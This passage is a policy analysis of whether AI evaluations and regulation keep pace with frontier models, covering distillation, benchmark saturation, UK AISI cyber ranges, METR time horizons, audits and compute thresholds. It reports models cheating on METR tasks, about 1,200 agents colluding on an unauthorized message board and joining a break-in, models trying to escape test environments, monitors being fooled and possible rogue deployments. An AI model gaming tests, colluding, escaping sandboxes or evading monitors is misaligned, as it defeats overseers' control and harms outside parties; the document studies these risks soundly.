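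Someone who downloads a model still has to run it. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 chips, and the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip is much weaker. The need for hardware slows down hobbyists more than criminals with some money, because 64 chips cost about $4,500 a day to rent at November's H100 price. Smaller models also improve, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year or less.

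Nobody regularly measures how long a small group takes to match a leading developer's model. The closest example in Epoch AI's newsletter is AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. But AlphaFold 2 needed little compute, so reproducing it cost much less than reproducing a frontier language model would.

### Why the wait is months instead of years

Epoch AI's data on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 can be compared directly with the formula. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much.

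If software progress is 3x a year, the lag formula predicts that a developer that could afford only Kimi K2.5's compute should have needed about 20 months to match GPT-5. At that rate, six months of software progress would cut the compute needed by about 1.7x, which leaves nearly 7x of the saving unexplained. At 10x a year, about 4x remains unexplained. Some of the unexplained saving may be measurement error, since Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative and Kimi K2.5 may do worse on private tests.

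Distillation could account for most of the rest. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in April and concluded that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold. For example, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Its developers also used other methods, so Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

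The gains are larger for narrow skills. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72%. Such training doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

But followers can also copy ideas. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI introduced o1, and used perhaps a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI cites reasoning models as a breakthrough that rivals copied quickly once they saw it was possible. R1's unexplained saving in compute is about as large as Kimi K2.5's, so a saving of that size doesn't prove that a developer used distillation.

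Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but poor at hacking. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would explain the uneven results, since Anthropic's safeguards block the outputs that would teach a model to attack. That is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. A month later, another follower's model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and Z.ai attributed every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. A follower can therefore gain a dangerous skill without paying again for the expensive first training run, which is the cost the lag formula counts.

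The table compares the options for the follower with $10 million after a $1 billion run. The last row uses the measured lag of four to eight months for open-weight models.

| What the follower does | Wait, if software progress is 3x a year | Wait, if it is 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trains alone | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Trains on a stronger model's outputs, cutting compute to a third | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
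| Trains on a stronger model's outputs, cutting compute to a fifth | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Downloads an open-weight model | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 8 months |

If distillation gives a fivefold saving and software progress is 3x a year, it shortens the wait by about 13 months. Downloading a model six months behind the frontier saves another 18 months. If software progress is 10x a year, each saves about seven months. These figures probably understate distillation's contribution, because the published model may have been trained on the leader's outputs.

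### Data that would settle how much

A fairly cheap experiment could measure distillation's contribution. Researchers would train one copy of an open base model on a frontier model's outputs and another on data made without them, then measure how much more compute the second copy needed to match the first. The tests should be unpublished and include hacking. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $1,600 at November's H100 price, and 100 billion tokens would cost about $40,000. The outputs would cost extra, and the frontier developer would have to allow their use.

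Governments would need records from both sides to learn how much followers distill. Frontier developers could give UK AISI and CAISI their estimates of how many tokens suspected distillers had collected, and when. Makers of open-weight models could disclose how much of their training data came from other companies' models. If the models trained on the most such data needed the least compute to reach their scores, distillation would be a likely cause, though their developers might also be the best at copying methods.

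To measure the effect of publication, evaluators could keep a dated record for each dangerous capability. They would note when a frontier developer first had it internally, when a second company matched it, when someone published an equal model, and when a group first trained one for under $10 million. The first date would have to come from the developer, in confidence if necessary. The last date may be hard to find, because few small groups have much reason to train their own model once a good enough one is free to download.

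## Can tests be built and run fast enough?

A dated record of capabilities needs tests that still work when the next model arrives, but tests become less useful as models improve. Evaluators choose a skill, write tasks, check the scoring, and run the test on one model after another until nearly all the best ones pass.

### How long a test lasts

The best data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with published scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 of them, many taken from major developers' reports. It calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest the test seems to allow.

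To measure this, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, and divide the difference by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five models' scores differ by less than the noise in the test. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91%. On a test with 400 questions, the index is 0.78, so the test is saturated. With 10,000 questions, the noise is smaller and the same scores give an index of 0.29.

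By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 55% of those more than five years old and, more worryingly, 43% of those less than two years old. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the age trend isn't statistically significant on its own, and the effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, as the example shows.

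Many test makers keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between private and public benchmarks, though only four of the 60 were private. That is too few to settle the matter, but the result makes sense because a developer can train for a type of question without seeing the actual questions. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. But benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

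A dangerous-capability evaluation can stay useful when every model scores close to zero, though an ordinary benchmark wouldn't. Such scores on a test of weapons design don't help rank the models, but they are very reassuring. Evaluators of dangerous skills therefore need headroom, meaning tasks that the best model still can't do.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

Models are quickly catching up with UK AISI's hardest cyber tests. Before April 2025 no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, but it failed on Cooling Tower, a second network that simulates industrial equipment. UK AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed both.

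| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
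| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, UK AISI warned that networks without defenses would soon no longer distinguish between the best models, and said it would test on hardened ones. It then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

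Zero Energy was much harder than the earlier networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with three separate groups of Windows machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models had to do original security research to reach it.

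A misconfigured router, which the review had missed, also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal servers from the start, though without any passwords. No security staff watched the network, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work in the simulation. So the result doesn't show that these models can break into a well-defended company. But UK AISI treats it as a minimum, since the models could do better with a larger budget or a human working with them.

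Zero Energy was still worth building. It showed a clear difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in the summer, and it led the NCSC to tell organizations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was out of date. But UK AISI no longer has a test network whose results could reassure anyone about the next model.

UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail frontier models by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills. If a harder test takes five months to build and evaluators start on it only when a frontier model beats the old one, it will be ready at about the time open-weight models catch up with that frontier model.

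It is also hard to know how difficult to make a test. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete doubled every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. If a test takes five months to build, models would be able to handle tasks 1.5 times as long by the time it is finished at the first rate, or 2.1 times as long at the second.

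### METR's task suite

To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do many of its tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This only works if the model fails a good number of tasks, because otherwise there is very little data to fix the upper end of the curve.

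In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an upper bound of 60. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the full range as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A government couldn't have ruled out that the model could do a week of skilled work. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

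The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people doing the same task would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its figure for any one model, but a decision about whether to release a model depends on that model's figure.

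### What longer tasks cost

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks. Suppose METR added fifty tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and had two people do each one. That would require 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work. At about $310 an hour, including recruitment, the total would be about $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. Failed attempts would add to the cost, because METR uses only the times of successful ones.

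The time a model takes to get from a horizon of *H* hours to one of *L* hours is

D × log₂(L/H)

where *D* is the doubling time. METR's latest estimate, for models since 2023, is 131 days. A model at 12 hours therefore reaches 32 hours after 131 × 1.42, or 185 days, which is about six months. Using only models since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days and the wait is about four months. The noise in the starting point matters even more. If Opus 4.6 was really at 60 hours, it had passed 32 already, and if it was at 5 hours, it would have taken its successors nearly a year.

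The evaluators also lose the time they spend building the tests. The table assumes that building takes five months, as it did for Zero Energy, and that the best model is at 12 hours when they begin.

| Length of the 50 new tasks | Human hours needed | Cost of timing | Useful life once finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,600 | $0.5 million | None (out of date three months earlier) |
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $1 million | 1 month |
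| 64 hours | 6,400 | $2 million | 5 months |
| 128 hours | 12,800 | $4 million | 10 months |

Each doubling of the task length doubles the cost and adds 131 days of use. A million dollars spent on 32-hour tasks would provide only about a month of use, so it makes sense to aim well beyond the current frontier. However, the longest tasks would probably take more than five months to write and time, so they would be useful for less time than the table shows. After another year at this rate, tasks would have to be 6.9 times as long to give the same headroom, and timing the equivalent of the 32-hour set would cost about $7 million.

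That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training runs cost hundreds of times as much. Money alone would not remove the delay, because timing a person on a three-week task takes at least three weeks.

Evaluators need to know how long tasks take people if they want to plot a trend in hours, but they can sometimes do without these times. Zero Energy gave a clear warning even though nobody had timed a person on it. METR and Epoch AI also have a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The original program provides the correct answers, so the tasks can be very long without a specialist writing each one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current models complete some tasks that would take a person weeks.

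A computer can check the result of every such task, and critics say this makes the tasks a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI show far shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports this, reporting that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at four hours or less, whereas METR had estimated 12 hours for a model from February.

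This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of when AI will automate research. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker also finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked.

METR has begun to respond to both problems. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgment than on coding.

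### Days to run a test

Even with a finished test, METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first get access to the model, try it on a small set of practice tasks, and choose the software tools that let it perform best. They then launch six attempts at each task in the main set, about 1,000 in all. The attempts should take a day, but tasks and servers break and have to be restarted. Finally, people check the attempts that look like cheating.

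The last step is getting harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so more computing power would not have made the estimate more certain.

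Outside testers often have less than a week with a new model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days where they used to get weeks. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between November 10 and 13, just before OpenAI released the model. The median run took 15.4 hours, so four days were enough if the runs were done in parallel. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who found a fault in the test after the first of four days would barely have time to fix it and start again.

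Limits on access can also use up the time available for testing. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. At a cap of one million tokens an hour, a run of that size would take about three days, and twelve would take about five weeks.

Computing costs are a bigger obstacle for some tests than others. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would cost about $7,000, which is small compared with the cost of five months of building. But if each of METR's 1,000 attempts cost as much as a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, evaluating one model would cost $168,000. UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which should reduce this cost.

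Realistic hacking tests have an unusual extra cost. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to bid for these against the Russian and North Korean governments. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so their behavior in a test may differ from their behavior in use.

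Money and better tools would ease most of these limits, but developers decide how long the testing window is. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary. That makes it harder for them to ask for more time. Government testing institutes may be in a stronger position because governments have some agreements with developers about testing.

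### When the test gets out

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a hacking evaluation of OpenAI's agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

During a test of its hacking ability, a model broke into other people's computers. UK AISI has also reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin describes models trying to get out of the test environment and onto the cloud machine it runs on, using whatever keys they can find.

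Evaluators of hacking skills therefore need secure facilities, much as people who work with dangerous viruses do. They need machines with no route to the internet and no passwords that work elsewhere, and someone watching who can stop the run. UK AISI said on October 1 that it had tightened the security of its evaluations and had more to do. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

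All this makes testing slower and narrower. Fewer organizations can afford such a facility, and an isolated network can't easily include the cloud services that most companies rely on; Zero Energy had none. A testing company that would once have needed a few rented servers may now have to choose between a realistic test and a safe one. Governments could help by building secure sites for outside evaluators to share.

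### Letting AI write the tests

In its November update, METR tested whether AI models could help evaluators keep up with rapid AI progress. It asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they may grade other open-ended work poorly.

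Automation works better for the parts of the job with a clear right answer. METR uses language models to flag possible cheating, which people then check. Models could also build many variants of a simulated network, since a program can verify whether an attack is possible. But the best models have already beaten tests of this kind, which have a known route into the network. People still have to decide what a test should measure and whether a high score means danger.

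### Trials with people

Benchmarks test a model without a human attacker. UK AISI did not measure how much GPT-6.2 Astra would help a person who already knew something about hacking. For biological weapons, how much a model would help an attacker is the main thing to find out. An uplift study measures that help directly, so it won't make a model that knows a lot but explains it badly look more dangerous than it is.

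These trials are slow. One on biological weapons development took months. If a trial takes six months and METR's trend holds, the best models will handle tasks 2.6 times as long by the time the results come out. METR also found that its method for measuring how much AI speeds up programmers had become less reliable, and it began looking at surveys and usage records instead.

A trial can show whether scores on cheap tests predict what people can do with a model's help, though it is too slow to guide a decision about releasing a model next week. If people with a model that scores 60% on a virology exam do no better in the laboratory than people without it, evaluators can worry less about the next model with that score. A few trials a year, each on a different danger, would be enough to check the cheap tests, provided the participants get a model close to the frontier.

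### Asking experts

When Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated research, the company surveyed 16 of its researchers instead. All 16 said the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

A survey takes days, and the 16 people surveyed had used the model on real work, which no benchmark could match. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Outside forecasters don't have that conflict of interest, but they often don't know what the newest models can do. Even well-informed outsiders make mistakes. UK AISI, for example, wrongly expected Zero Energy to last through 2026.

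OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. People may exaggerate here too, but exaggerating is harder than when they rate a model from one to ten.

Records of actual use are better still, because they cover thousands of tasks that nobody chose for a test. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded on 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code to serve models. Such records help assess dangers that arise inside the company, such as AI speeding up its own development. They reveal much less about the danger of biological weapons, because staff don't use the agents for that kind of work.

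### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the threshold that matters, because a badly behaved model could already do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence for this. Testing earlier would also relieve the time pressure, because a tester who gets each version of a model over three months can fix broken tasks along the way and only has to confirm the results in the last few days.

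Some companies once tied tests during development to growth in compute, and a few results have changed how they handled a model. Such testing is harder for outsiders. Each new version needs its own set of runs, so testing five versions costs up to five times as much as testing one. An unfinished model may also lack skills that it gains in the last weeks of development, so a low score midway is weak evidence about the finished model. The developer also has to show outsiders how well its next model is coming along, which it normally keeps secret.

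### Audits from the inside

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went furthest in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also reviewed past incidents and how each company monitored its agents.

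A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and learned things about the company's monitoring that no benchmark score could have shown. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

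METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not hide a large one from a company that was looking for it, or keep it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

Auditing a company holds up better than benchmarks as models improve, because an auditor can still learn something from the company's safeguards after a model has passed every available test. A four-day window before one release also matters less, since the auditor examines the company at regular intervals.

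The staff needed is fairly small, so a shortage of people isn't the obstacle. In the autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is 44 person-weeks, so doing the same at four companies twice a year would take 352, or about eight people working full time, though they would have to be very good.

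Developers can restrict public access to the evidence behind outside evaluations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Readers can't check most of the reasons because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff likewise had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

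METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. This is a real safeguard, but a company that dislikes an audit can decline the next one. The redacted evidence could go to a government body under the same secrecy, so that someone besides the auditor and the company had seen it.

### Signs that testing is keeping up

For each serious danger, evaluators should have at least one valid test that a new model mostly fails on the day it comes out. That would be the clearest sign that tests are keeping up. If tests take five months to build and the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 131 days, the hardest tasks must be at least 2.2 times as long as the newest model can handle, or they will be out of date before their replacements are ready. METR's suite was reliable for tasks of up to 16 hours when Opus 4.6 could handle tasks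 of 12 hours, a ratio of 1.3.

Evaluators could publish that ratio for every release, along with a few other figures:

- how long each new test took to build, compared with how long it lasted
- how many days outside testers had with the finished model, and at what usage cap
- the share of frontier models that they finished testing before release (in May, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5)
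- how much of their main evidence the developer let them publish

Test makers should also write down in advance how long they expect a test to last. UK AISI did this for Zero Energy, so anyone can see how far off the forecast was. One wrong forecast may be bad luck, but if the next few are wrong in the same direction, test makers are making their tests too easy.

The next version of Zero Energy will be a good test of whether building harder networks still works. UK AISI plans to isolate the network better and to start models from two positions, one outside and one inside. If a new model succeeds from the inside but fails from the outside for several months, UK AISI will have regained some headroom in the skill where models have improved fastest. If the model succeeds from both positions within days, harder networks can probably no longer show that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators would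 then do better to assume that models have the capability and test the defenses instead.

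## Can laws and regulators keep up?

Evaluators can find a dangerous capability, but usually only a government can force a developer to act on the finding. Some laws apply to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, while a US order of June 2026 selects models by what they can do. Government institutes also test many new models by agreement with the developers. As compute grows and costs fall, these arrangements go out of date in different ways.

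### Fixed compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

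California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

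New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures but takes effect only on January 1, 2027. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The federal government has also used compute thresholds, but in rules that can be issued and withdrawn quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued that month, also used 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department rescinded the framework four months later.

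If frontier training compute grows 5x a year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

12 × ln(10) / ln(5) ≈ 17 months

If frontier training runs just reach 10²⁵ FLOP today, they would reach 10²⁶ in 17 months and 10²⁷ in just under three years, which is about as long as lawmakers have taken to put a single compute threshold into effect.

| Law | Threshold | Period | Growth in frontier compute over the period | Who can change the threshold |
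|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2024 (became law) to August 2026 (enforcement began) | 25x | The Commission, without a new law |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2025 (introduced) to January 2026 (in force) | 5x | The legislature |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | June 2025 (first passed) to January 2027 (in force) | 12x | Probably only the legislature |

The EU row leaves out the years of negotiation before the Act passed. California's year also understates the time taken, because SB 53 was a second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A law took effect 23 months after that first bill was introduced, and frontier compute would have grown more than 20x in that time.

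### Too many models and too few

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might be. The newest of these models date from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. If the number is growing steadily from 33 towards the 165 that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects for the end of 2028, there are now about 65. This estimate is rough because the projection ranges from 103 to 306 and the two sources don't count exactly the same models.

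The higher threshold only postpones the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, its low scenario gives 61 and its high scenario gives 528. Many of these models will be far behind the frontier by then. The list of 33 already includes Inflection-2, which used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute.

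Dangerous models can fall below a legal compute threshold as training requires less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above the EU threshold, but that Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5 within six months, is below it. It estimates that both models are below California's higher threshold.

Poorer followers are even further below the thresholds. At November's rental prices, the follower with $10 million could afford about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. California's lawmakers anticipated this and included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

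New York's RAISE Act originally covered some cheaper models. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it also applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million and the developer had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no such clause.

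Revising the threshold more often would not solve this, because it would have to rise 5x a year to keep covering only the leading developers, but fall as fast as software improves to keep covering the same capability.

| Years after a threshold of 10²⁶ | Threshold that covers only the frontier | Threshold that covers the same capability, if software progress is 3x a year | The same, at 10x a year |
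|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

Even at the slower rate, the two thresholds are 225x apart after two years. A government that wants to watch the leaders and catch dangerous followers needs a separate rule for each.

### Who can change the number

The EU comes closest to having both. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it can do so by delegated act, which changes details without a new law. The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark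 AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The EU's research service published studies of the threshold in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), but the official text of July 27, 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

Slow procedure doesn't explain this, because EU lawmakers amended the Act itself in about eight months, partly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed these other changes on November 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and the same July text includes them. The Commission may prefer a low threshold because providers can challenge the presumption. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and can argue at the same time that their model doesn't belong in the class, according to the European Commission's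 *Article 52*.

Enforcing a low threshold takes staff, though. The AI Office unit that supervises the most advanced models has 37 officials and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal. That is about one official for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. With 165 models at the end of 2028, there would be more than four models per official.

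The unit has at least started quickly. On August 29, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, 27 days after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests were about model security and outside evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

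California gave its regulators much less power. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If lawmakers introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as they did with SB 53, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. By then, frontier compute would have grown 25x since SB 53 took effect. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation every year.

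New York's law falls between the two. An office in the state's financial regulator will enforce it and can make rules "as needed", including new reporting duties. It probably can't change the 10²⁶ figure, which is part of the statute, but from 2028 it will recommend updates each year. Large developers will pay the office's running costs, so its budget could grow with the industry.

Both state laws could also be overturned. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that they are prime targets for a federal challenge. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

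### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system based on AI models' hacking ability. The order contains no compute threshold.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to build a classified benchmarking process and decide what level of hacking ability warrants attention. The NSA's director then determines which models pass that level. These are the order's "covered frontier models".

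The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing will be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, which can include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

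*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an official said the agencies finished the framework by the deadline. They moved far faster than any of the legislatures, and frontier training compute grows only about 30% in 60 days. The agencies can replace the benchmark whenever they need a harder one, without asking Congress.

A capability threshold also covers dangerous models that are cheap to train, which a compute threshold can miss. It avoids the fourth view's objection to compute as a measure of danger, too. Brianna Rosen and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the order as a foundation for managing more capable models later. Their collection of reactions, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, also includes colleagues' praise for the order's support for defenders.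 The order turns the second view into policy by setting up a clearinghouse to check software flaws and distribute patches, and by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools.

Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can't see or contest the benchmark. "You can't decline the label," he wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

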